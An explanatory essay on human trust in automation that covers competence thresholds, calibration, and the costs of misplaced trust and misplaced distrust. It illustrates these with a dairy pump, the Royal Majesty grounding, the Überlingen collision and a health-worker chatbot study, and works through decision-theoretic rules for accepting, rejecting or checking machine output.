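# How competent must a machine be before people trust it? Thresholds, errors and their costs

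## What does it mean to trust or distrust a machine?

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, a field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with technical systems. It concerns how people judge whether a machine is good enough to rely on, and what happens when they judge wrongly. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review of research for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, defines automation as any device or system that performs, wholly or partly, a function that a person used to perform. That definition covers both autopilots and software that sorts photographs.

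In a dairy, for example, a pump pushes raw milk through a heater. If the milk flows too fast, it leaves the heater too cool to be safe, and if it flows too slowly, it overheats and the plant falls behind. At the start of each shift, the operator uses a switch to choose between setting the pump's rate by hand and leaving it to an automatic controller.

The controller's competence is how well it does this job. Suppose it picks a suitable rate 96 times in 100. The operator doesn't know this figure and has only an impression from earlier shifts. The operator compares that impression with a threshold, which is how good they think a controller must be before they can leave it alone. An operator who has a fair impression of the controller and wants 90 good settings in 100 will trust it. A colleague on the next shift who has the same evidence and an equally fair impression, but wants 98, will distrust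 it.

Trust is the attitude of someone who judges the machine to be above the threshold. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Most later studies adopted this definition. Both conditions matter, because nobody needs to trust a pump that cannot fail or one whose failures do no harm. Reliance is observable behaviour, such as whether the operator then leaves the machine switched on.

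People sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little. Lee and See mention pilots who trusted their autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. They also mention the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. In their example of too little trust, paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers, so the mills lost some of the benefit.

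### Where the idea comes from

Kelly and colleagues trace the experimental study of trust in machines to Neville Moray's group at Toronto, particularly Bonnie Muir's doctoral work. Muir, who set out her theory in papers published in 1987 and 1994, started from trust between people and asked how much of it carries over to machines. Jieun Lee's thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), describes the resulting theory in detail and repeats some of the Toronto experiments.

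In 1983 the sociologist Bernard Barber described trust as a set of expectations. People expect persistence, meaning that the laws of nature will hold tomorrow and other people will go on behaving decently. They expect what Barber called "technically competent role performance", as a patient expects a surgeon to operate well. They also expect fiduciary responsibility, meaning that someone with a duty towards them will put their interests first. A patient can be confident of a surgeon's skill and still wonder whether the operation is for the patient's benefit.

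Muir combined the expectation of competence with the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between behaviour based on skill, on rules and on knowledge. In the dairy, a controller would need skill to hold a steady flow, rules to send cool milk back through the heater, and knowledge to cope with an unfamiliar fault. A controller could be excellent at holding the flow but useless at handling the fault, so a single percentage for "competence" always applies to a particular task.

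The theory also draws on a model of trust in close relationships that the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna published in 1985. In their model, trust rests first on predictability (the partner acts consistently), then on dependability (the partner is a reliable sort of person), and finally on faith that goes beyond the evidence. Muir crossed these with Barber's expectations in a table. In the row for competence, an operator would first see the controller respond the same way to the same temperature, then come to consider it dependable, and finally expect it to manage in conditions unlike any before. In *Understanding Is Key*, an analysis of trust in a real-world automated system, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) say that in the first stage of such models, the operator forms a mental picture accurate enough to understand and predict the system.

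A theory of trust based on marriages and surgeons applies only partly to a pump. Persistence and competence carry over fairly easily. Responsibility is harder to apply because a pump has no motives or obligations, although the people who built it might. Muir expected competence to matter more, and Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found in a simulated process plant that operators' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. That finding is much of the reason for describing the threshold as a level of competence. But the simulated plant left little room for bad motives, and it is less clear that competence would matter most for an assistant that recommends products its maker sells.

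Expecting a machine to perform competently also implies a standard, because somebody has to decide what counts as competent. This standard is the threshold, which older texts call the user's "criterion".

### Four combinations, of which two are mistakes

A machine is either competent enough for its task or it is not, and a person either trusts it or does not. Kelly and colleagues draw the resulting possibilities as a chart with the system's reliability on one axis and the person's trust on the other. They stress that reliability belongs to the machine and trust to the human, which is why the two can disagree. In the terms used so far, the chart looks like this:

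| | The person trusts the machine | The person distrusts the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is competent enough** | Well-placed trust | Misplaced distrust |
| **The machine is not competent enough** | Misplaced trust | Well-placed distrust |

Suppose the dairy needs a controller that gets the rate right at least 95 times in 100. A controller that manages 96 is competent enough, so the operator who demands 98 is wrong to reject it. If the dairy replaces it with a cheaper model that manages only 92, the operator who is content with 90 will be wrong to accept it, and the one who demands 98 will be right to reject it.

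People can also make these mistakes when their threshold is right but they misjudge the machine's performance. An operator might demand 95, as the task requires, and still trust the cheaper controller after watching it during an unusually good week and concluding that it gets 97 right. From outside, this looks the same as setting the threshold too low, because in both cases the operator trusts a machine that does not deserve it. The remedies differ, because showing operators the controller's true record would help the one who overestimates it but not the one who already knows the record and thinks 92 is enough.

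The match between trust and competence is called calibration, a term that Lee and See trace to Muir's 1987 paper among others. They plot trust against capability on a graph. Trust matches capability along the diagonal, exceeds it above the line (overtrust) and falls short of it below (distrust). They also describe resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences between machines. An operator with poor resolution trusts a controller that is right 70 times in 100 about as much as one that is right 99 times, and no choice of threshold will help that operator tell them apart.

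Calibration and thresholds are related but not interchangeable, because calibration treats trust as a matter of degree, whereas a threshold divides it into trust and distrust. Poor calibration therefore need not lead to a mistake. An operator who rates the 96 controller at 99 is somewhat too trusting on Lee and See's graph, but still reaches the right verdict because both numbers are above the threshold of 95. If the threshold is in the right place, a wrong estimate does damage only when the estimate and the machine's actual competence fall on opposite sides of it.

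This two-way division is a simplification. Lee and See acknowledge this about reliance, which they discuss as engaging or disengaging the automation, although it is often more graded than that. The dairy operator could leave the pump on automatic and check the thermometer every minute, which is neither full reliance nor rejection. The simplification is useful because many decisions do end in a switch that is on or off, or in advice that someone accepts or rejects.

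### The trouble with "mistrust"

Researchers do not agree on what to call the two mistakes, trusting a machine too little and trusting it too much. Kelly and colleagues write that neither mistrust nor complacency is desirable, so they use "mistrust" to mean too little trust. *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, a 2021 experiment by Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, uses "mistrust" for trusting a system that does not work and "distrust" for failing to trust one that does. It cites Muir's 1987 paper for the distinction, and Kelly and colleagues also draw on Muir's work. Jieun Lee lists overtrust, mistrust and distrust as possible outcomes of first using a machine, which suggests that mistrust is different from the other two. Other writers use "mistrust" for any trust that does not fit the machine.

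The word "distrust" is only a little less ambiguous. Lee and See use it to mean trust that falls short of what the machine can do, which makes distrust a mistake by definition. Kelly and colleagues say that a person can correctly distrust an unreliable system, which is closer to ordinary English. The phrases "misplaced trust" and "misplaced distrust" are clumsier, but they make clear whether the person trusts the machine too much or too little, and they allow for sensible distrust. Anyone who reads that a new display "reduced mistrust" has to find out which mistake the writer meant before deciding whether that is an improvement.

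Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the terms misuse and disuse to describe how people behave towards automation. Lee and See explain that misuse happens when people rely on automation inappropriately because they have unwittingly violated some assumption on which it depends, while disuse happens when people reject what the automation can do. Misuse tends to go with misplaced trust, and disuse with misplaced distrust, but the behaviour is distinct from the attitude because people do not always act on their attitudes.

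### When trust and reliance come apart

Definitions of trust range from something a person thinks to something the person does. Jieun Lee reports that Victor Riley defined it in 1994 as the operator's own estimate of the probability that the automation will get its next action right. In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which became the most widely accepted definition of trust between people. Others have defined trust as the state of being at risk.

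Lee and See sort these definitions with a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. They argue that trust is an attitude. Riley's probability is then a belief, and the threshold affects which attitude that belief produces. The two operators in the dairy believe the same thing about the controller, but one demands more of it than the other, so their attitudes differ.

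Other factors also affect whether people who trust a machine rely on it. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. In other cases, engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill matter too. Someone who thinks highly of an automatic controller may still switch to manual because they believe they can do better. An operator who thoroughly distrusts a pump's automatic control may still leave it on because three alarms are sounding elsewhere in the plant and nobody is free to run the pump by hand. A researcher who equated trust with reliance would wrongly record the hurried operator as distrustful and the overburdened one as trusting.

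Muir and Moray found a high correlation between trust and use in their simulated plant, so trust as an attitude is usually a fair guide to use. But the attitude may not be needed at all. Kelly and colleagues report some evidence that air traffic controllers do not think in terms of trusting their equipment. To them, a tool either works or does not, and they will not use it again after a critical failure. The reports on one such tool, which alerts controllers to developing conflicts between aircraft, never use the word "trust".

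Yet the history of this alert suggests that the controllers' own description is incomplete. The alert had known reliability problems, but controllers came to accept it and rely on it anyway. Kelly and colleagues conclude that people will trust automation as long as they understand its limitations and can see what they gain from it. If that is right, whether people rely on a machine depends on how well it performs, what they understand about its failures, and what they want from it.

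The distinction matters in experiments because researchers cannot observe trust directly. They either ask people about it or infer it from what people do. Ingram and colleagues examined both trust and behaviour in a study of 74 participants, who worked through 160 images with a classifier that labelled each one, sometimes wrongly. The participants accepted or rejected the labels. Half of the images were cropped and blurred. From the acceptances alone, an experimenter could not tell whether a participant trusted the classifier or accepted its label only because they could not make out the picture.

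## Why do misplaced trust and misplaced distrust cause different errors?

Misplaced trust leads people to accept a machine's output, including its errors, while misplaced distrust leads them to do the task some other way and make errors of their own.

Suppose the dairy has the cheaper automatic controller, which picks a suitable rate 92 times in 100 when the job needs 95. An operator who is content with 90 switches it on and turns to other work. Someone who expected bad settings would watch the thermometer, but this operator sees no need to, and much of the point of automation is to free people from such watching. If the controller runs the pump too fast, the dairy starts losing milk at once, and the loss grows until somebody notices. Underheated milk can go back through the heater if the error is caught within a minute, but after three hours it may already be on the lorries.

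The harm from distrusting a competent machine depends on how well people manage without it. If the dairy has the better controller, which is right 96 times in 100, an operator who demands 98 will set the pump by hand all shift. If that operator chooses well 90 times in 100, the dairy gets ten bad settings per hundred instead of four. It also pays for a shift of extra work, and the operator may miss an alarm elsewhere in the plant. But an operator who chooses well 97 times in 100 would make one fewer bad setting per hundred than the controller, and would cost the dairy only the labour.

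### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* went through the first of these sequences over a day and a half. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. Within about an hour, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading, but ignores wind and current. An east-northeasterly wind slowly pushed the ship off its line, while the map on the bridge showed it on track.

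The receiver gave only a feeble warning. It chirped for one second and then displayed the small letters "DR" and "SOL" on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed it to read that mark. The officers knew what the letters meant, but none noticed them until after the grounding.

Most of the officers' checks depended on the GPS itself. One alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Both now used the same speed and heading, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. Every hour the officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, as the master required, but they took the positions from the GPS. A separate Loran-C receiver, which used radio stations on land, was working throughout. The chief officer and the navigator testified that they compared it with the GPS from time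 to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The second officer regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed.

On the second evening, the chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare on the water kept him from seeing it directly, but the GPS showed the ship on track, so he assumed it was the right buoy. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who had the next watch, never saw the following buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". He took no action when lookouts reported red lights that ships in the lanes do not normally see, and then blue and white water ahead. At 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket,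 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the grounding caused about $2 million in damage and about $5 million in lost revenue.

The loose cable directly caused very little of this. For most of the voyage the ship was in open ocean, where an error of a few miles endangered nobody, and checking the Loran-C as the ship neared the coast would have revealed the problem. The fault became dangerous because it went unnoticed for so long. Trust made the officers check less, and it also affected how they interpreted what they saw, as when the second officer noticed that the buoy was missing and blamed the radar.

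The officers' trust in the GPS had once been reasonable. The NTSB suggested that after three and a half years of reliable service, they may have thought they no longer needed a second, independent source. Their threshold for trust was probably not the problem, since no officer would knowingly have accepted positions that were 17 miles out. The GPS became far less accurate in one afternoon, and they did not lower their estimate of its competence. Misplaced trust does not explain the whole accident, because someone had also left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual three metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

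### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane were on crossing paths over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two such aircraft come too close, their computers coordinate and issue opposite instructions, so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

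The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders. The air traffic controller in Zurich was working two stations alone while his colleague rested, and he noticed the conflict late. With 43 seconds left, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and the captain ordered the descent at once. Just as the controller finished speaking, TCAS issued an instruction to climb. The copilot pointed this out. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, repeated his order. Meanwhile, the Boeing's crew were obeying a TCAS instruction to descend. On the Tupolev, TCAS issued an instruction to climb faster, the copilot spoke up again, and eight seconds later the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing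 all 71 people on board.

The captain had rejected a correct instruction from TCAS and followed the air traffic controller's instead, but the controller did not know that the Boeing was also descending. It is less certain whether the captain distrusted TCAS. The BFU offered three possible reasons for his choice. He may have expected so much of air traffic control that he was reluctant to question it. He may have had reservations about TCAS and its authority to override a controller. Or he may not have known that TCAS normally sends the other aircraft the opposite way. The investigators could not tell which of these applied, or whether all of them did.

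The accident is a clear case of under-reliance on TCAS, but it is a case of misplaced distrust only if the decision reflected reservations about the system. It may equally have reflected misplaced trust in a human. Someone choosing between two conflicting sources of advice cannot reject one without relying on the other, so a single decision can involve both mistakes.

The airline's documents gave the captain some reason to put the controller ahead of TCAS. The Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, though it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The pilots had attended a TCAS course but had never practised with the system in a simulator. A captain with that preparation might well hold TCAS to a higher standard than the controller.

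### Who gets the blame, who notices and who pays

When misplaced trust leads to an error, people can argue over whether the fault lies with the machine, its maker or the person who failed to catch the error. On the *Royal Majesty*, a piece of equipment had failed, so investigators had a fault to examine, but the NTSB began its statement of probable cause with the officers' overreliance on automation, followed by the company's training and the design of the bridge system. After misplaced distrust, the visible error is a human one, and it may look just as it would have if the machine had never existed. Over Überlingen, both sets of TCAS equipment had worked, and the BFU attributed the accident to the late instruction from the ground, the crew's manoeuvre, poor staffing at night and contradictory rules about TCAS. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids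 criticism* noted that the Swiss air traffic service, Skyguide, was the most widely criticised party.

That makes everyday distrust harder to notice. When someone acts on a wrong output and things go badly, investigators can find the output, like the false positions on the ship's chart. A right output that nobody used leaves little trace. A dairy operator who never switches the controller on doesn't learn what it would have chosen, so misplaced distrust can go uncorrected. The paper mills that Lee and See describe, whose operators rejected automatic controllers, lost some of the benefit without having an accident to investigate. Überlingen is unusual because the recorders preserved the rejected instruction. Accident reports probably underrepresent misplaced distrust.

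The pace of the task decides how long either mistake stays reversible. An operator who rejects a machine today can sometimes switch it on tomorrow, but the Tupolev's captain had little more than half a minute to reverse his distrust. The ship's officers, who trusted their machine, had some 33 hours to discover their error and steer back. With misplaced trust, however, people have stopped looking for a reason to reverse it, so they may waste whatever time they have.

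The losses also tend to fall on different people. In the dairy, the distrustful operator does extra work and the company bears the other losses, while the trusting operator may pass underheated milk on to customers. But there are exceptions. The *Royal Majesty*'s owner lost revenue while its ship was under repair, and the dead over Überlingen included the two Boeing pilots, who had followed their TCAS instructions.

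### A chatbot for health workers

Both mistakes also occur with AI systems that give advice in words. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, studied 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These workers are women, typically with a high-school education, who support mothers and newborns in their own communities. The researchers showed them mock-ups of a chatbot's WhatsApp answers, half right and half wrong, and asked whether they would follow each one. Four versions of the chatbot gave the same information in different voices. For instance, one used stories from fellow health workers, and another used the formal language of the health department.

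One worker read false advice from a chatbot that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard of such a rule and it confused her, but she agreed to follow it after the chatbot added that another worker from her health centre had advised the same. She thought it might be an update that her training had not covered. Like the second officer with his missing buoy, she noticed something odd and explained it in a way that assumed the machine was right. In real life, a child might have gone without the vaccine, and the mistake might have gone unnoticed unless the child later caught measles.

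Another worker caught a wrong answer because its official style made her slow down and compare it with what she already knew. The chatbot was wrong in both cases, and the outcome depended on how carefully each worker checked its answer.

The same workers, using the same tool, also made the opposite mistake. On routine questions they rejected between about one in ten and one in four of the right answers, depending on the version. Some of these questions concerned the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, which a baby should get at birth but can still have up to the age of one. A worker who rejected that answer and believed that a baby who missed the dose at birth could no longer have it would also leave a child unvaccinated. No patient was at risk in the study, and agreeing with a mock-up is not the same as acting on its answer during a home visit.

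### Does distrust only preserve existing care?

Wadhwa and colleagues argue that accepting a chatbot's wrong answer can do more harm than rejecting a right one. If a health worker rejects a right answer, she falls back on the existing standard of care, meaning her training, supervisors and peers, so at worst the chatbot has failed to help. If she accepts a wrong answer, she can harm the patient, for example through a mistaken dose or bad advice to the family. Designers should therefore guard against over-reliance first.

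A worker who trusts a wrong answer may do something her training would never have led her to do, whereas one who rejects a right answer can still ask a colleague. India has nearly a million of these workers, and a wrong answer from a shared chatbot could reach many of them in the same form, while their own mistakes would vary.

The argument's weakness is that it depends on how good the "existing standard of care" is. Suppose a worker without the chatbot makes the right decision 90 times in 100, and that all wrong decisions do equal harm. If she rejects 100 right answers, she makes 10 wrong decisions that the chatbot would have prevented. If she accepts 100 wrong answers, she makes 90 wrong decisions that she would otherwise have avoided. The argument holds in this case, since accepting wrong answers does nine times as much harm as rejecting right ones. For a worker who is right 60 times in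 100, the figures are 40 and 60, and for one who is right less than half the time, rejecting right answers does more harm than accepting wrong ones. The gap shrinks further if the worker and the chatbot get the same questions wrong.

According to the study, these workers often have limited training, minimal supervision and delayed access to expert advice. One said that her supervisor was a few kilometres away and that she rarely had a phone signal at work. Another had stopped asking about her mistakes after her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. These two may have no supervisor to fall back on, and the chatbot is there partly to fill that gap.

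Delay also weakens the argument, even when the people a health worker turns to instead of the chatbot give good advice. A worker who doubts the chatbot's advice on a late BCG vaccine can wait a week for a second opinion with little risk, because the baby has until its first birthday to get the vaccine. But if the chatbot rightly advises her to refer a woman with signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, a week's wait could kill the woman. Wadhwa and colleagues themselves list a missed referral for pre-eclampsia among the life-threatening failures. Their argument therefore holds for the vaccine but not for pre-eclampsia, and the same worker may ask the chatbot about both on the same day.

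The argument does not consider that the old way of working may stop being safe once other people rely on the machine, as happened at Überlingen. When the aircraft collided, the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original height. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Boeing would probably have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed beneath it. The Tupolev's captain did what a crew without TCAS would have done, but the Boeing's crew were following TCAS. This is why the BFU insisted that the system makes sense only if crews everywhere comply with it. A health service would create a similar problem if it cut back supervisors' visits because its workers had a chatbot, since a worker who rejected the chatbot's advice could no longer fall back on the old standard of care.

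## Where should the threshold lie, given what each error costs?

A health worker who reads a chatbot's answer does not know whether it is right. Whether she should accept it depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm would come from accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one.

Let p be the chance that the answer is right. Let A be the loss from accepting a wrong answer, meaning how much worse things turn out than if she had rejected it. Let R be the loss from rejecting a right answer, compared with accepting it. If she accepts, she loses A whenever the answer is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, so her average loss is (1 − p)A. If she rejects, her average loss is pR. She should therefore accept when

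(1 − p)A < pR.

Adding pA to both sides gives A < p(A + R), and dividing by A + R gives

p > A / (A + R).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two losses are equal, it is 0.5, and she should accept any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong. If the loss from accepting a wrong answer is nine times the loss from rejecting a right one, the threshold is 0.9. If it is one-ninth, the threshold is 0.1. A threshold that low can be sensible. Suppose the chatbot advises her to refer a pregnant woman with signs of pre-eclampsia. A needless referral wastes a journey, but a missed one may be fatal, so she could sensibly follow such advice even if it were right only one time in eight.

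Only the ratio of the two losses affects the threshold. Doubling both leaves it unchanged, so high stakes alone are no reason to demand more of a machine. Over Überlingen, either wrong choice could kill everyone aboard the Tupolev, so its captain had reason enough to follow TCAS if he thought it more likely to be right than the air traffic controller.

Someone who follows the rule perfectly will still make errors. If the threshold is 0.9 and a chatbot's answers are right 97 times in 100, a worker should accept them, and three in every 100 she accepts will be wrong. Accepting those three counts as over-reliance, but her trust in the chatbot is not misplaced.

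### Trust as a bet

Social scientists developed this rule to explain why people trust one another. The sociologist James Coleman set it out in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, in the 1981/82 yearbook of the Wissenschaftskolleg, a research institute in Berlin. The paper retells a story about the London merchant bank Hambros. On a Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned to say that an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his vessel until it was paid £200,000. Within minutes, the manager of the bank's Norwegian department had arranged the payment, with nothing signed.

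Coleman treats the manager's decision as a bet. The manager should place it if the odds of winning, P/(1 − P), exceed the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain, L/G. This is the same rule expressed as odds, with L for A and G for R. The bank's gain was future business from the shipowner, which nobody could price exactly. If the manager had valued it at £10,000, the odds of repayment would have had to be better than 20 to 1, a probability of about 0.95.

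Another sociologist, Diego Gambetta, described trust in 1988 as a level of subjective probability. In a passage quoted in Furlong's *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, he says that calling someone trustworthy implies that the probability of their doing something helpful, or at least harmless, is "high enough" for us to consider cooperating with them. Gambetta's definition doesn't specify how high that is. Coleman, who returned to the rule in a 1990 book, derives the threshold from the possible gain and loss.

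Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) describe how Snijders and Keren measured the risk in a trust game as (S − B)/(G − B), where S is what a player gets by declining to trust, G is what the player gets if trust turns out well, and B is what the player gets if it turns out badly. A player who can keep $10 or risk it for either $15 or $8 should trust if the chance of getting $15 is above 2/7, or about 0.29. This is the same ratio as A/(A + R), because the numerator is what the player loses if trust turns out badly and the denominator is that loss plus the possible gain.

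Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, has a similar cut-off called the criterion. In *Costs and Benefits in SDT*, a Hanover College teaching page, students assign a value in cents to each of four results (hits, correct rejections, false alarms and misses) and then look for the criterion that earns the most. But this criterion applies to the strength of the evidence, so its best position also depends on how common the signal is.

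Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed a less numerical account, in which a person takes the risk of relying on someone if their trust exceeds a threshold of perceived risk. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) applies this to AI and interprets "perceived risk" as what the person expects to happen without the machine's help. In its example, a driver with plenty of time on an ordinary rush-hour commute has little to gain from following an outdated navigation system onto local roads. But if an accident has blocked every lane, staying on the usual route is riskier than following the system.

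### Good enough, or better than the alternative?

The driver's two commutes differ in the fallback, which is what happens if the person rejects the machine. The fallback determines both A and R. Suppose a health worker can consult a chatbot on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a child can still have a vaccine, and every wrong answer does the same harm, C. Without the chatbot, she is right with probability q, and her errors are independent of the chatbot's.

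Accepting a wrong answer does extra harm only if she would have answered correctly herself, so A is qC. Rejecting a right one does harm only if she would have been wrong, so R is (1 − q)C. These add up to C, so the threshold, A/(A + R), is q.

For such tasks, workers should therefore trust a chatbot that is right more often than they are. The threshold would be 90 correct answers in 100 for a worker who gets 90 right, but only 60 for a worker who gets 60 right.

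Often the worker will already have her own answer when she reads the chatbot's. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the chatbot is right 96% of the time and the worker 90%. Out of 1,000 questions, they will disagree on about 132, and the chatbot will be right on 96 of those. So when they disagree, the chatbot is right only 73% of the time, far below its overall 96%. She should still follow it, because either error now costs C and the threshold for these disputed questions is therefore 0.5.

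If the worker and the chatbot tend to get the same questions wrong, A and R change, but the comparison still holds, because she makes as many errors as the chatbot if she always accepts its answers and as many as she would alone if she always rejects them. The comparison no longer holds if some errors do more harm than others. Relying on a chatbot that errs less often than she does may still be worse if its errors include mistaken doses.

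People who reject a machine also have to do its work. Suppose a bad pump setting costs the dairy €500, and setting the pump by hand takes €10 of an operator's time. Accepting the controller's setting saves the €10 whether the setting is good or bad, so A falls by €10 and R rises by €10. Their sum stays at €500, and the threshold drops by 10/500, or 0.02. The threshold is 0.95 for an operator who sets the pump well 97 times in 100, which is one way to arrive at the dairy's requirement of 95 good settings in 100. It is 0.88 for an operator who sets the pump well only 90 times in 100. The cheaper controller, which is right 92 times in 100, is therefore competent enough to replace the second operator but not the first.

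The same arithmetic gives the cost of a mistaken verdict. Rejecting instead of accepting changes the average loss by pR − (1 − p)A, which equals (A + R) times the difference between p and the threshold. In the skilled operator's place, someone who demands 98 and rejects the controller that manages 96 costs the dairy 500 × 0.01, or €5 a setting. Someone who settles for 90 and accepts the cheaper controller costs it 500 × 0.03, or €15. A mistake costs little when the machine's competence is close to the threshold, and steadily more as it moves away.

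### When checking is worth its price

In Coleman's model, a person who declines to trust walks away. James (2001) objects in *On the Reliability of Trusting* that people have other options, such as insurance, sanctions or monitoring. In James's model, an employer either trusts an employee or pays to monitor the work, which catches a shirker only some of the time.

Someone who doubts a machine can likewise check its output. Suppose that a check costs c and always finds the truth. Checking then costs c whatever p is. Accepting is cheaper than checking when (1 − p)A is less than c, which means when p is above 1 − c/A. Rejecting is cheaper when pR is less than c, which means when p is below c/R. With A = 90, R = 10 and c = 3, the person should accept above 0.967, reject below 0.3 and check in between. The average losses are as follows:

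| Chance that the output is right | Loss from accepting | Loss from rejecting | Loss from checking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 72 | 2 | 3 | Reject |
| 0.50 | 45 | 5 | 3 | Check |
| 0.90 | 9 | 9 | 3 | Check |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 3 | Check |
| 0.98 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 3 | Accept |

Without checking, the threshold would be 0.9. At that point accepting and rejecting both lose 9, so a perfect check is worth up to 9 there and less at any other value of p. In general, if c is at least AR/(A + R), checking is not worthwhile at any value of p. Coleman makes a similar point about bankers, who look for information to move their estimate of the odds well away from the point of indifference.

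Most of the checking band lies below 0.9. If an output had an even chance of being right, a person who could only accept or reject it would reject it, at an average loss of 5. Checking it brings a loss of 3 and lets the person keep the output if it is right. When the loss from checking is small enough, people can therefore get some use out of machines they should not trust.

Doctors face the same three options when they can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test first. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two. Ten years earlier, the engineer C. K. Chow had worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should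 decline to classify an item instead of guessing. If the machine is choosing between two labels and both errors are equally bad, declining makes sense only if it is less than half as bad as an error. The formula AR/(A + R) gives the same limit when A and R are equal.

Real checks are imperfect, and Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds take account of a test's reliability and risks. Suppose the check in the table still costs 3 but catches only 80% of wrong outputs, although it never rejects a right one. The upper limit of the band falls only slightly, from 0.967 to 0.958, but the lower limit rises from 0.3 to 0.75. An imperfect check like this is still useful for a machine that is nearly good enough, but it cannot make a poor one usable. The hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* took up the officers' time and could not have caught the GPS error.

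Much of the drawback of AI advice is the time experts spend on disagreements with it. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out that advice can improve an expert's decision only when it contradicts what the expert already thinks, which is also when the expert loses time reconciling the two. They compare using AI advice to having two radiologists read every image, which improves accuracy but is not widely done in the United States because of the cost.

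Wolczynski and colleagues propose that an AI system give advice only when it is expected to be worth more than the time the expert would spend considering it, allowing for the chance that the expert will reject it. If a piece of advice would save €20 on average when followed, but the expert follows such advice one time in four, it is worth only €5, and the system should withhold it if considering it takes €6 worth of time. In their tests, such systems added more value than the alternatives. The tests used real data but simulated the experts' responses, so they show that the approach can work if the designers have a good model of how each expert takes advice.

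### Relying on the wrong cases

The calculations so far use a single value of p for a machine, but most machines are better at some cases than at others. A person can rely on a machine as often as they should and still do badly by accepting its output in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates this error from relying on the machine too often or too rarely.

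They define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person follows the AI when it disagrees with what the person would have said alone. To find the appropriate level, they imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, knows the odds that each is right, and always picks the better one. That decision-maker's score is the benchmark. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is higher. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most anyone could gain by combining the human's and the AI's recommendations.

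Suppose a health worker and a chatbot disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The chatbot is right on 45 of the 50 questions about vaccines and 15 of the 50 about local services. Always following the chatbot gives 60 right answers, which is the baseline. Following it on vaccines and ignoring it on local services gives 80, which is the benchmark. The worker only vaguely senses that the chatbot is better on vaccines. She follows it on 40 vaccine questions and 30 local services questions, chosen at random within each group, and gets 60 right.

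She lost the 20 answers for two reasons. First, she followed the chatbot 70 times when 50 would have been best. Someone who had to follow it 70 times but chose the questions perfectly would have got 72 right, so relying too often accounts for 8 of the 20, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She lost the other 12 because she followed the chatbot on the wrong questions, which is discrimination loss. Moving her threshold could recover the 8, but to recover the 12 she would have to get better at telling when the chatbot is right.

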